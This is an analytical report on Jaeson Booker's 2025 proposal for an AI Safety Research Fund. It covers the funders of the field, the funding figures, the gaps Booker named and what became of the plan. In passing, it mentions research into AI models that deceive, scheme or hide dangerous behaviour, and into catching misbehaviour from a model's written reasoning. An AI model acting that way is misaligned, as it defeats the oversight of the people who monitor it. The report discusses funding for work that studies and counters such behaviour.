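# Jaeson Booker on gaps in AI safety funding

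## Who Booker is and how AI safety was funded in 2025

Jaeson Booker is a former software engineer and an independent researcher in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. In 2025 they argued that the field had too little money, that most of it came from a handful of donors, and that the funds distributing it were slow and hard to reach. Booker also thought that people outside the usual circles would give far more if asked, and proposed a new charity, the AI Safety Research Fund, to raise money from them.

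The usual circles were mostly in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Many of its members believe in longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, and they provided much of the early money for AI safety.

*Funding to attend AI Conclave*, a funding request from about 2023, gives Booker's fullest account of their background. They had founded several technology start-ups and worked on blockchain projects, including an energy token, a voting system for companies and security audits of blockchain contracts. In 2021 they took two introductory courses in AI safety, one technical and one on governance. Later, during a stay at the Centre for Enabling EA Learning and Research, they worked on a simulation of how governments might cooperate on AI safety. A grant from the Centre for Effective Altruism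 and Effective Ventures paid for further independent study. They then joined the online training that the alignment researcher John Wentworth ran for MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors. One of their posts won a prize from Superlinear, a site that runs contests in the field. The post proposed aligning AI with the help of consensus mechanisms, the procedures by which the computers behind a blockchain come to agree. In the later planning document for the AI Safety Research Fund, Booker also lists AI Safety Camp, where participants work on research projects in teams.

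Booker had been looking for money themselves. They had a profile on Manifund, a public website where people request money for projects and anyone can comment or donate. An older version of the profile lists Booker as the founder of a project called AI Safety Strategy and shows three funding requests. One was for room and board at AI Conclave, a month-long gathering, at $7,000 for the full four weeks. Booker answered the site's standard question about what might make the project fail by saying that the money might not come in time. The only person who replied publicly advised Booker to write more about themselves and how their attendance would help AI safety.

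Booker had been a small donor as well as an applicant. They gave $500 to a contest run by AI-Plans, whose founder, Kabir Kumar, later became an adviser to the new fund, and $100 to the team behind the forecasting project AI 2027. Booker listed no experience of running a fund, and commenters on the proposal soon brought that up.

Booker's case appears in a proposal, a planning document and the fund's website. Booker posted the proposal on Manifund in about June 2025, and the recorded debate is in the comments there, where five people discussed it with them. The planning document is longer and dates from the second half of 2025, since Booker marks the steps up to September as completed and expects to pay out the first grants in October. In it, Booker also judges each existing funder. The grant-listing service Granted AI had copied the website's wording by May 2026. The website and the planning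 document are fundraising material and have a promotional tone. The comment thread is better evidence of how strong the argument was, because there Booker had to answer people who knew the funders well.

### How a grant reaches a researcher

Independent researchers have no employer, so a grant usually has to serve as their salary. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which specialised in small grants, estimated that $1 million paid for roughly ten person-years, split between independent research and career changes.

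Most donors in the United States want to deduct their gifts from their taxable income, which generally means giving to a charity registered under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. A new fund that lacks this status can use a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that accepts tax-deductible donations for it and typically charges a fee. A donation can pass through more organizations than the donor would guess. For example, someone who gives to the *AI Risk Mitigation Fund* through the donation site Every.org is legally giving to Every.org, which then makes an unrestricted grant to a second charity, Effective Ventures Foundation USA.

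An evaluator then reads the application, forms a view of the applicant and recommends a sum. Some funders employ evaluators full time, while others use part-time evaluators. The LTFF relied largely on people who spent most of their week doing research or policy work, or running organisations. In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), the departing manager defended this approach, arguing that full-time grantmakers spend too little time in contact with the work they are judging. But part-time evaluators have few hours to give, and the same manager conceded that small grants in particular benefit from dedicated staff.

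Before a recommended grant is paid, Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors, looks into the organisation's governance, confirms its registration and asks about any big changes ahead. After the transfer, the grantee signs a letter confirming receipt and agrees to answer later questions.

Large funders sometimes give money to another organization to distribute. Open Philanthropy, the biggest funder in the field, gave the research nonprofit FAR.AI $12 million to pass on to academics and independent researchers. FAR.AI said on its *Grantmaking* page that it could consider only people nominated by established experts, because of "limited evaluation capacity". It had the money but not enough time to read open applications. Grantmakers call this a capacity constraint, meaning that staff time or skill limits how much a funder can do, and extra donations alone don't remove the limit.

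Small grants make the problem worse because much of the work of making a grant is the same whatever its size. Using funders' public grant records, Stephen McAleese found that the median AI safety grant was about $25,000 at the LTFF and about $257,000 at Open Philanthropy. If each grant took twenty hours of reading, checking and paperwork, giving away $1 million in median-sized grants would take the LTFF 800 hours for forty grants, and Open Philanthropy about 80 hours for about four. The twenty hours are only an illustration, and big grants do get more scrutiny, so the true gap is presumably less than tenfold.

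Funding individuals is harder in some ways than funding established charities. An established charity has accounts, a board and a history, while a person leaving a software job to try alignment research may have only a few blog posts. The LTFF's manager also counted grants to individuals among the legally complex kinds, along with grants to for-profit companies and to work close to policy advocacy, and recalled that many of these took a disproportionate amount of time. Over the years, the manager became less willing to consider them.

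### The funders in mid-2025

In January 2025, McAleese updated his estimate of the size of the AI safety field in 2024. He counted spending on research meant to reduce the risks of advanced AI and left out nearer-term concerns such as privacy and fairness.

| Source of money | 2024 estimate (millions of dollars) |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 63.6 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 13.2 |
| US National Science Foundation, safe learning programme | 10.0 |
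| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | 9.9 |
| Future of Life Institute | 5.0 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 4.0 |
| AI Safety Fund | 3.0 |
| Manifund | 1.5 |
| Other | 1.0 |
| **Total** | **111.2** |

The table leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. McAleese had earlier estimated that at about $32 million a year for four companies, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. He was also unsure of the Future of Life Institute's figure, which he inferred from the programmes it had announced.

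These numbers are now out of date. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the total on Longview's website rose from $89 million to $266 million in the first half of 2026. That increase is larger than McAleese's figure for the whole field in 2024, though Longview also funds work on nuclear weapons. In mid-2025, however, $111.2 million was a reasonable estimate of the funding available, and one organisation accounted for 57 percent of it.

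Booker and the commenters write "OpenPhil" because the organisation was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025, when it became Coefficient Giving (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, and the couple work closely with Coefficient Giving on where the money goes. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) reported that Coefficient Giving had nearly 150 staff across all causes, from malaria to farm animals. Other donors supplied about 15 percent of the funds it raised or directed in 2024, and it typically advised people who wanted to give $1 million or more a year.

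The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) mainly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. For each round, it recruits outside evaluators, called recommenders, rather than leaving the choice to permanent staff, and combines their views through a procedure called the S-Process. According to EA Funds, evaluators rank the projects by priority, funders choose which evaluators to defer to and how much, and funders who want the same project share its cost. Twelve recommenders took part in 2025. In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), SFF said it expected to distribute $34.92 million.

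The LTFF distributed far smaller sums. It had been making grants within EA Funds since 2017 and was still open in 2025. By the time it announced its closure in 2026, it had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, according to EA Funds, an average of about $43,000. It was the obvious place to apply for someone without a job at a laboratory or a university. Its remit covered the long-term future in general, but in its last years most of the money went to AI. It was also less separate from the big funders than it appears in the table, since McAleese found that about 40 percent of its income in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy.

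Small donors could also give to the Emerging Challenges Fund, which Longview opened in August 2022 for gifts of any size. Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* reports that the fund took in $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, about $690 each on average, and made six grants. The fund covered engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons as well as AI. It suited organisations more than beginners, because it preferred projects that a wide range of donors could understand and that benefited from having many backers, according to Giving What We Can's *Longview Philanthropy*.

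The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM), launched in December 2023, dealt only with AI. Early in 2025, its *Reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI* still reported no grants. To show donors its judgment, ARM listed grants that the same few people had made for the LTFF, including $200,000 for computing at David Krueger's research group in Cambridge. One of those people was Caleb Parikh, who also led EA Funds.

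The AI Safety Fund (AISF) has no connection with Booker's charity, despite the confusingly similar name. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in October 2023 through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, with philanthropic partners including Tallinn. It had a little over $10 million. At first an outside body, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund. In June 2025, the month Booker's proposal went up, Meridian announced its own closure, and according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page, the forum began managing the fund directly then.

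Manifund works differently from all of these. It hosts public requests like Booker's, and it also gives chosen experts, called regrantors, a budget to hand out on their own judgment. Staff review each grant before paying and can veto it, but Manifund promises to defer strongly to the regrantor. Regrantors explain their choices in public, where other funders can read them. Manifund thinks early comments from two regrantors, Evan Hubinger and Ryan Kidd, probably helped the research group Timaeus raise more money from the SFF. Kidd was later the most persistent questioner in the thread under Booker's proposal.

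## Where Booker sees the shortfalls

Booker's most prominent complaint, the shortage of money, is also the one that has aged worst.

### Too little money

In the planning document for the AI Safety Research Fund, Booker compares a projected $360 billion for AI capabilities in 2025 with $110 million to $130 million a year for safety, and calls this a ratio of 2,800 to 1. That roughly matches the $130 million figure, which gives about 2,770 to 1, while $110 million would give about 3,270 to 1.

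Booker gives no source for the $360 billion. EMARKETER's *GenAI arms race* gives a similar figure, $364 billion to $400 billion, for the capital spending that five technology companies planned for their 2025 financial years. If Booker's figure is based on that spending, most of it was for data centres and cloud capacity, which serve paying customers as well as researchers. Some had little to do with AI, since about a quarter of Amazon's budget was for things other than its cloud business.

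The safety figure fits McAleese's total of $111.2 million for 2024 in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, so Booker was probably comparing one year's spending on buildings and chips with the previous year's grants. McAleese's total leaves out most university research as well as the companies' own safety teams. The university share could be large, because McAleese cites a rough estimate that academia contributes about as much to AI safety as effective altruism does, even after heavily discounting loosely related work. *The non-EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety* puts American safety spending at $1 billion to $2 billion a year, presumably on a much broader definition, which would cut the ratio to between 180 and 360.

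Grants also grew very quickly. The funder bulletin of mid-2026 has figures for most of the large funders, in millions of dollars:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
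| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 4 |
| **Total** | **541** | **1,780** |

Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit, Schmidt Sciences is Eric and Wendy Schmidt's science foundation, and the OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI. Lightcone Commons and BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, began making grants in 2026. Two small funds would add roughly $13 million a year.

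The totals count some money twice. Coefficient Giving donates to BlueDot, for example, and Lightcone Commons started with money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and the LTFF. These overlaps are small, and the forecasts are a bigger source of error. Longview's $350 million is double its growth in the first half of 2026. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is a guess, and it includes biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Coefficient Giving's $400 million, however, may be too low, because it covers only the grants it has made public.

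Some of the jump since McAleese's count may also come from a wider definition of safety. But much of the growth is real, since Coefficient Giving's technical grants alone rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. Using the bulletin's total, Booker's ratio for 2025 falls to about 670 to 1. It would be about 390 to 1 for 2026, when AI infrastructure spending was heading for about $700 billion (Goldman, 2026, *Big Tech hyperscalers will spend $700 billion on AI infrastructure this year*).

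But such a ratio can't show how much safety spending would be enough. A better argument starts from what people will pay to stay alive. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten) summarises a paper by the Stanford economist Charles Jones that takes this approach. American policymakers value a statistical life at about $10 million, so removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. Jones calculates that if AI poses a risk at least that large over the next decade, the United States should spend between 1 and 8 percent of its GDP each year on reducing it. The low end is about $290 billion, and the 2026 total above is 0.6 percent of that.

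Booker doesn't use this argument, though it supports their conclusion much better than the ratio does. It depends on how big the risk is and whether spending reduces it. People have no reason to pay $100,000 for research that doesn't lower their chance of dying. So the case for more money depends on what the next grants would fund.

### The gaps Booker named

Marcus Abramovitch put roughly that question to Booker in the comments on the AI Safety Research Fund's Manifund page. Abramovitch asked Booker to name any gap the existing funders left, any important work going unfunded because current donors neglected it, and any donors who would give to AI safety but weren't doing so. The list of existing funders included AISTOF, which JueYan Zhang set up in 2023 to fill urgent gaps quickly. Booker admitted to not knowing AISTOF well, a significant omission because the fund was meant to solve one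 of the problems Booker was describing.

Booker pointed to a survey and three organisations on the first two questions, but named nobody on the third question. They said there was too much "whale hunting" for billionaires, and that they would look for small donors and for wealthy people who were already worried about AI but had few links to the field.

The survey came from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, listed 105 technical research areas and invited 515 researchers to rate the ones they knew about. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 did so. For each area they marked, on a scale from 1 to 5, how far they agreed with two statements:

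- Importance: solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in damage.
- Tractability: an additional $10 million or so over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

The researchers then multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. These areas came top:

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
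|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |

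These scores come from very few ratings. Three people rated the importance of the top area and four rated its tractability. Booker reports that the survey identified 15 areas as both important and tractable, but two of the 15 on the published list miss its cut-off of 4 on both scales, so 13 qualify.

Respondents were not asked whether these areas were short of money. The sentence Booker quotes as a finding of inadequate funding comes from the survey's introduction, where it helps explain why the survey was worth doing. The closest thing to a finding comes from written comments, in which five of the 31 respondents who favoured work on anticipating dangerous capabilities said the main bottleneck was a lack of funding for top talent.

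The survey results still slightly support Booker's view that experts saw good uses for more funding. The tractability statement is about *additional* money, and 52 of the 53 respondents rated at least one area as both important and tractable, although they may have been rating their own fields.

The survey is weaker evidence that existing funders were ignoring the best areas, because O'Brien and colleagues list several grants in them. Open Philanthropy had given $25 million for tests of AI agents on realistic tasks and was offering $40 million across 21 research areas, including models that hide dangerous behaviour. Respondents also preferred practical testing and monitoring and ranked traditional machine learning theory near the bottom, whereas Booker hoped to fund unconventional and theoretical research.

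The three organisations were AI Safety Camp, Lighthaven and Apart Research. Booker said the camp had struggled for money and almost shut down, despite a good reputation in the field. It survived, which makes it an example of unreliable funding rather than of a project that funders had missed.

Lighthaven, a conference campus in Berkeley, California, belongs to Lightcone Infrastructure, which also runs the forum LessWrong. The campus had about $3.6 million in expenses in 2025, including $1 million in mortgage interest, and earned about $3.2 million from clients. Lightcone needed about $3.1 million in donations that year for all its projects and raised almost exactly that. It then sought at least $2 million for 2026 and warned that with less than $1.4 million it would probably close and sell the campus. Lightcone stayed open, and in 2026 its head, Oliver Habryka, announced Lightcone Commons,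 the new fund in the table above.

Apart Research, a nonprofit known for its research hackathons, is Booker's best example. According to Booker, Apart had done better than expected with an earlier LTFF grant, but the LTFF turned down its next application because the LTFF was short of money, and Open Philanthropy didn't answer in the expected time. If that account is right, another funder that had money and replied promptly could have helped. Apart was still operating later in 2025, when Booker wrote the planning document, which lists Apart's co-founder Esben Kran as a future adviser to the fund.

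All three were well known to funders, while Booker wanted to find beginners and odd projects that nobody had noticed, so these cases don't answer Abramovitch's question very directly. Lighthaven also needed far more money than a new fund hoping to start with $100,000 could give. The cases do support a different complaint, that a respected organisation could be in trouble within months if one or two funders changed their minds.

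### Too few donors

In the thread, Booker gave two examples of money disappearing suddenly. The first was the FTX Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency exchange FTX financed. It opened in February 2022 and shut in November, when FTX went bankrupt. McAleese estimates that it gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August. Recipients had to return many of the donations made after 11 August. By one account, people who had already left their jobs to start safety organisations then had to compete with more applicants for the same amount of money as before.

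Booker's other example was Good Ventures. By January 2025 it had stopped funding, among other things, many right-leaning think tanks, research on whether digital minds could be sentient, and organisations linked to the "rationalist" community around LessWrong. This is why Lighthaven had such trouble. Lightcone believed that its former backers had left because of political and institutional constraints, and that they still thought its work cost-effective.

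Someone who evaluated applications in one of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds guessed that groups Good Ventures wouldn't fund could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money, and that in that round they had to clear a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than other groups did. These are one person's guesses, but Coefficient Giving similarly estimates that the AI safety projects it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal projects Good Ventures funds. If so, money from a new donor was worth more than the same amount from Good Ventures, which is about the strongest support for Booker's case.

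Funding became more concentrated in 2025, when Coefficient Giving's share of the bulletin's total was 74 percent, up from 57 percent of McAleese's total the year before. Its share should fall to about 56 percent in 2026, though the three largest funders together would then supply 90 percent. Established organisations can spread their risk across several funders, which an independent researcher living on one small grant can't do. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), for example, lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among FAR.AI's backers.

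Booker also argued that relying on a handful of donors narrows the research, because people propose what those donors already believe in. This is plausible but hard to check from outside, because nobody can count the applications that people never wrote. The planning document has no example of a good idea lost this way. Elsewhere on Manifund, Booker described research on cooperation between AI systems as "severely underfunded", without giving figures.

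Booker's harshest criticism in the planning document is that most funders have deep connections to the major AI labs and that outsiders see a "revolving door". They single out only the AI Safety Fund, whose connection is obvious. Together, that fund and OpenAI's Superalignment grants, the money that came openly from AI companies, made up at most 12 percent of McAleese's total for 2024. "Most" was therefore an exaggeration as a description of where grants came from in mid-2025, unless Booker was thinking of friendships and investments that they don't list.

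By late 2026 the worry looked much more reasonable. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reported that Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion and that its seven founders say they will give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. The company also matches employees' gifts by up to three to one. But the founders' pledge is "voluntary, revocable", according to Canelakes (2026) in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, and all these sums rise and fall with the share price. In the main estimate of *AI safety philanthropic capital*, a forecasting model, future money comes from just two sources, the Anthropic founders and the OpenAI Foundation.

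Critics fear that such donors will fund technical research that suits the companies and underfund campaigns to slow or stop AI development. Some also argue that Anthropic's approach to safety, which includes building ever stronger models to study them, may be wrong, and that its staff are the people least likely to fund efforts to find out. Independent evaluators such as METR, which tests companies' models for dangerous abilities, would find it hard to take OpenAI Foundation money and keep their credibility.

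Others reply that technical research is worth funding no matter who pays for it, and that donors without company ties can move their own money to advocacy. Thousands of employees deciding separately could also be more varied than two or three foundations. But many are busy and will probably hand the decisions to the same few advisers. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* predicts that effective altruism will have an outsized influence on where the money goes. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so there is little evidence yet about what they will support.

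### Slow and opaque decisions

Booker writes that some funders promised decisions in four weeks but took more than five months on average, and that the uncertainty harmed applicants psychologically. Booker doesn't name the funders.

The LTFF's published response times are better than that, though it is the obvious fund to suspect. Its median response time between January 2022 and April 2023 was 29 days. Its mean over its whole history was 54 days, but the LTFF warned that this number was very unstable. Esben Kran, the Apart co-founder, noticed the difference and asked whether a few very long waits explained it. A few such waits could produce that gap. For example, if nine applicants each hear back after 29 days and a tenth waits 279 days, the median is 29 days and the mean is 54.

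Kran also asked for separate figures for successful applications, because quick rejections pull the median down. This matters for Booker's complaint because delay most hurts applicants with a real chance, who may be turning down a job while they wait. According to the LTFF's figures, the typical applicant got an answer in about a month, but the people it eventually funded may have waited much longer. The figures also stop two years before Booker wrote. In 2026 people in the field were still complaining that good projects often waited three to six months, so five months is believable as a common wait, though perhaps not as any particular fund's average.

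Booker also claimed that major funds had no full-time staff dedicated to AI safety. This was wrong about the biggest, Coefficient Giving, which had about 70 people working on AI safety by mid-2026. Few of them chose grants, though, and Booker was right that grantmakers were overstretched even there. In late 2025 its technical safety team consisted of three grant investigators, and the team's grants passed $140 million that year. One former grantmaker recalled that the organisation rejected promising proposals, or left them waiting too long, because nobody had time to evaluate them properly.

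### No easy way for ordinary people to give

Booker's example of a neglected donor is a software engineer earning $100,000 to $300,000 a year, who has no "easy and obvious way" to donate to AI safety. The planning document goes through the existing options and finds a fault in each:

- Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund do little outreach to small donors.
- The LTFF and Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund take donations online, but Booker thinks longtermism puts people off, and both funds also support work on other risks.
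- The AI Risk Mitigation Fund had held no public grant rounds.
- Manifund expects donors to read proposals and judge them.
- The AI Safety Fund got most of its money from AI companies, in Booker's view, and might not be able to make any more grants.

Most of this was fair in 2025. No grantmaking fund was devoted to AI alone, open to everyone and widely advertised. But Booker offers no evidence that longtermism deters donors, and the Emerging Challenges Fund attracted more than 2,000 of them in 2025. They gave $1.5 million, about 0.3 percent of the bulletin's total for that year. McAleese estimates that members of Giving What We Can, who promise at least a tenth of their income to charity, give a similarly small amount to AI safety, about $1 million a year. Ordinary donors clearly provided very little, but these figures don't show whether they lacked a convenient fund or weren't very interested.

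Booker's doubts about the AI Safety Fund turned out to be mistaken. In December 2025, six months after taking over the fund, the Frontier Model Forum named 11 organisations and universities that had received more than $5 million in total, including Apollo Research, FAR.AI and the University of Toronto. The grants averaged more than $450,000. According to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the recipients came from more than 100 proposals, which the fund had requested in late 2024, and the remaining money will go to narrowly defined projects on urgent problems.

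## The fund Booker proposed

Booker planned to run the AI Safety Research Fund full time, with one part-time helper for operations. A group of advisers would recommend projects and approve or reject grants. Besides Kabir Kumar, the advisers included Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician who studies collective decisions; Seth Herd, a former neuroscience researcher who now works on alignment; and Pip Foweraker, who had helped run a fiscal sponsor called Ashgro.

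### Raising the money

The AI Safety Research Fund's Manifund page groups prospective donors by the size of their gifts. Anchor donors would give $10,000 to $25,000, founding supporters $1,000 to $5,000, and everyone else a regular sum starting at $10 a month. For the larger gifts, Booker was "aiming more for sub-billionaires". For the smaller ones, they planned grassroots campaigns and meant to try social media, academic contacts and events, then put more effort into whatever worked.

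The longer-term goal was more than $1 million a year. Reaching $1 million would have taken about 8,300 donors giving $10 a month, or about 1,450 giving $690 each, the average gift to Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund in 2025. The second figure is two thirds of the number of donors that fund had. Large gifts were a much quicker way to start, since four anchor donors giving $25,000 each would have covered the $100,000 Booker wanted for the launch. But the fund would then have started out dependent on a few people, which was the weakness Booker saw in other funders.

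Booker also wanted to build an online map of the field for donors, and the planning document links to a small demonstration. The map would divide alignment research into subfields that a layperson could understand and list the researchers in each that the fund wanted to support. A donor could then give to a subfield or directly to a researcher. This would be more satisfying than giving to a general pot, and easier than reading proposals on Manifund. But it would leave Booker with less control over the mix of grants, because donors might all choose the same popular subfield. American donors also generally can't deduct gifts to a particular person, so the fund would have needed the final say.

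The fund's later website offered donors more influence than that. According to the copy of its text on Granted AI, donors could receive a seat on the advisory board, chances to co-author papers and, apparently at the highest level, "direct research direction". The website advertised the fund's independence from any single funder, but if the advisers still approved grants, a donor could have bought a say in who received the money with a big enough gift.

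### Choosing the grants

Booker wanted to do one job at a time. In the AI Safety Research Fund's planning document, each cycle has four periods:

1. The fund raises money.
2. Booker and the advisers set a strategy for the amount raised.
3. The fund looks for good applicants, perhaps rewarding people who find them.
4. The fund decides who gets a grant.

Raising money before each application round makes sense for a charity with one full-time worker, who would know how much there was to spend before inviting anyone to apply. But a researcher whose money runs out just after a round closes would have to wait through another period of fundraising before the next one. An open application process like the LTFF's avoids that wait.

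Applicants would first fill in a short form so the fund could quickly reject people it was very unlikely to support. The rest would complete a longer form. Once the fund had grown, Booker planned to split this second stage, with fewer questions for small grants and closer checks for large ones. The planning document defines small grants as those up to $20,000 in one place and under $10,000 in another. By the LTFF's estimate that $1 million pays for ten person-years, $10,000 would support a researcher for about five weeks and $20,000 for about ten. The LTFF's median grant was about $25,000, so at least half of its grants would have been too big for the simpler form under either limit.

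Every applicant would get an answer by a stated date. Booker planned to base those dates on pessimistic forecasts and set hard internal deadlines, which is a sensible response to the delays they complained about. They also promised regular updates "if delays occur", so they allowed for some answers being late.

Booker planned to set no fixed limit on operating costs and keep no separate budget for staff, to avoid the capacity constraints that held back other funders. Later they would hire grant managers, each responsible for the applications in one subfield and for a projected share of the money. This arrangement might have kept decisions quick, but donors couldn't have known how much of a gift would reach researchers. That uncertainty mattered most at the beginning, because one full-time salary could use up most of $100,000, and the fund's plans don't include a figure for Booker's pay.

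The fund would be open to individuals at any stage of their careers and to organisations that didn't legally exist yet. Booker was interested in unconventional ideas, including AI modelled on the brain. After 12 to 24 months, the fund would leave its fiscal sponsor and become an independent charity, with the advisers as its trustees.

### A portfolio of risky bets

Many funders in effective altruism try to estimate how much good a grant will do for its cost. Booker rejected this because they thought the "math" was "often meaningless" and mainly served to justify intuitions the grantmaker already had. They wanted to build a portfolio of researchers and judge the results together, as angel investors do. Angel investors fund very young companies, expecting most to fail and a few to make up for the losses. After making a grant, the fund would keep in touch, introduce the researcher to possible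 collaborators, write references and perhaps give more money.

Other funders have described their grantmaking in similar terms. Manifund likens its regrantors to angel investors in its reply to *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, and EA Funds describes the grants from its new Transformative AI Fund as tolerant of failure.

There is a good argument for working this way. Nobody can predict very accurately what a newcomer will discover, and a funder who demands strong evidence for every grant will tend to choose people with a track record. If most of the value in research comes from a few projects, missing one of them can be a bigger loss than funding several that fail.

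Suppose the fund spends $100,000 on ten grants of $10,000. Each has a 10 percent chance of producing research worth $200,000 to the field, and otherwise produces nothing. On average, one grant succeeds and nine fail, so the fund gets $200,000 worth of research for its $100,000. Ten grants that each reliably produced $12,000 worth of research would yield only $120,000.

The risky portfolio still has about a 35 percent chance of producing nothing. With thirty grants instead of ten, that chance falls to about 4 percent, so the method suits a bigger fund than the one Booker was starting. If each risky grant has only a 5 percent chance of success, the ten together produce $100,000 worth of research on average, and the safe grants are the better choice. So Booker would still have needed rough guesses about how likely a project was to work and how much it would matter, and those guesses make up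 most of a cost-effectiveness estimate.

Angel investors also find out eventually how well they did, because someone buys the company or it goes out of business. Research has no sale price, so Booker proposed to look at how much research the grantees did, how many other researchers built on it, and what new insights it produced. Someone would have to decide how many ordinary papers are worth one real insight, and it's hard to see what they would use except the intuitions that Booker distrusted in other funders. Some of these measures also work against the aim of finding neglected ideas. Almost any grant adds to the amount of research, and other researchers will usually build more on work about a popular topic than on work about an obscure one.

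### The first candidates

The planning document names one group and two individuals that Booker was ready to fund immediately.

The group was Aether, which studies the safety of AI agents built on language models. It mainly studied whether people can catch a model misbehaving by reading the reasoning it writes out as it works. Aether (2025) reported about $200,000 from an anonymous funder, enough to last until 1 December of that year. Seth Herd advised both Aether and Booker's fund, and the planning document lists both roles.

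Aether needed money, but it was already known in the field. Its other advisers included researchers at Apollo Research and Google DeepMind. It acknowledged that all the major AI companies were thinking about the same problem, but it considered some parts, such as better benchmarks, relatively neglected. Aether survived past December, and in January 2026 it was advertising for one or two more researchers, at about $100,000 a year each, on contracts to the end of 2026. Paying one of them for a year would have used all the money Booker hoped to launch the fund with.

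Samuel Gélineau is a software architect and programming-language researcher who was working on alignment in their spare time and wanted to do it full time. Programmers use type-checkers to prove, before a program runs, that certain errors can't occur. Gélineau wants to do something similar for neural networks, proving in advance that an AI will satisfy a stated safety property. This requires stating the property exactly, which is much easier for a type error than for harm to people.

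Sandy Fraser, an engineer with more than 20 years of experience, works on choosing where a neural network stores a concept, so that people can find the concept and remove it. In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) tried this on tiny networks that compress a colour into four or five numbers and then reconstruct it. They labelled only about 83 of 96,064 training examples as red, and during training they pulled the network's internal representation of those examples towards a direction they had chosen. When they removed whatever pointed in that direction, the network could no longer reproduce red. Its error on red rose from 0 to 0.28, close to the 0.25 they expected if red came out as a middle grey, while lime and purple were unaffected.

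Deleting red permanently was harder. Setting the relevant weights to zero also damaged cyan, because the network had been using the same part of its memory for other colours. Fraser and Wielopolski solved this by training a new version, pushing all colours out of the reserved space early in training and then pulling red back in. Deletion then removed red and left the other colours they tested intact. These results come from the most selective of the best models from 60 training runs, and deletion quality varied more across the full set. The method's value for safety depends on whether it works on language models, where concepts are far messier than colours.

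Fraser looks like a good choice in hindsight. One of the posts that Booker cited, *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering*, showed only that a network could learn to put red in the right place. It listed suppressing and deleting red as the next experiments. The later paper reported both experiments, and a workshop at ICLR, a major machine learning conference, accepted it in 2026. Yet *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, a summary of the work from the same year, says the team is still "actively pursuing funding". Fraser fits Booker's description of a promising independent researcher without reliable support better than Aether does.

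### What came of the plan

Booker appealed for donations on Manifund. The fund would start operating once it had $25,000 in pledges, and Booker aimed to raise $100,000 in total before the first grant round, then planned for September 2025. The first donations would pay for the fiscal sponsor's fee, setup costs and the first grants. The charity Anti Entropy had agreed to be the sponsor on condition that Booker raised some initial money.

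The appeal had raised nothing on Manifund by late November 2026, when Booker's profile there showed no money coming in except their own deposits. The fund may have had other income, since Booker also invited pledges through an online form and later accepted donations by PayPal, Zelle and bank transfer.

By the time of the planning document, the fund had a different sponsor, the Institute for Education, Research, and Scholarships (IFERS). Booker doesn't explain the change, but dated the sponsorship to July 2025, the website to August and the opening for donations to September. The first grants, due in October, and an impact report, due in December, are not marked complete.

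The website text that Granted AI copied describes a different fund. It no longer takes applications. Researchers send links to their existing work, and volunteer scouts can nominate people and earn places on a leaderboard. The fund displays its chosen projects in a queue and adds new ones when donations have paid for those already there. This saves researchers a lot of time and Booker from reading long forms. But it drops one of the best features of the original plan, the guaranteed reply date. Even a researcher in the queue can't know when the money will arrive, because that depends on how quickly people donate.

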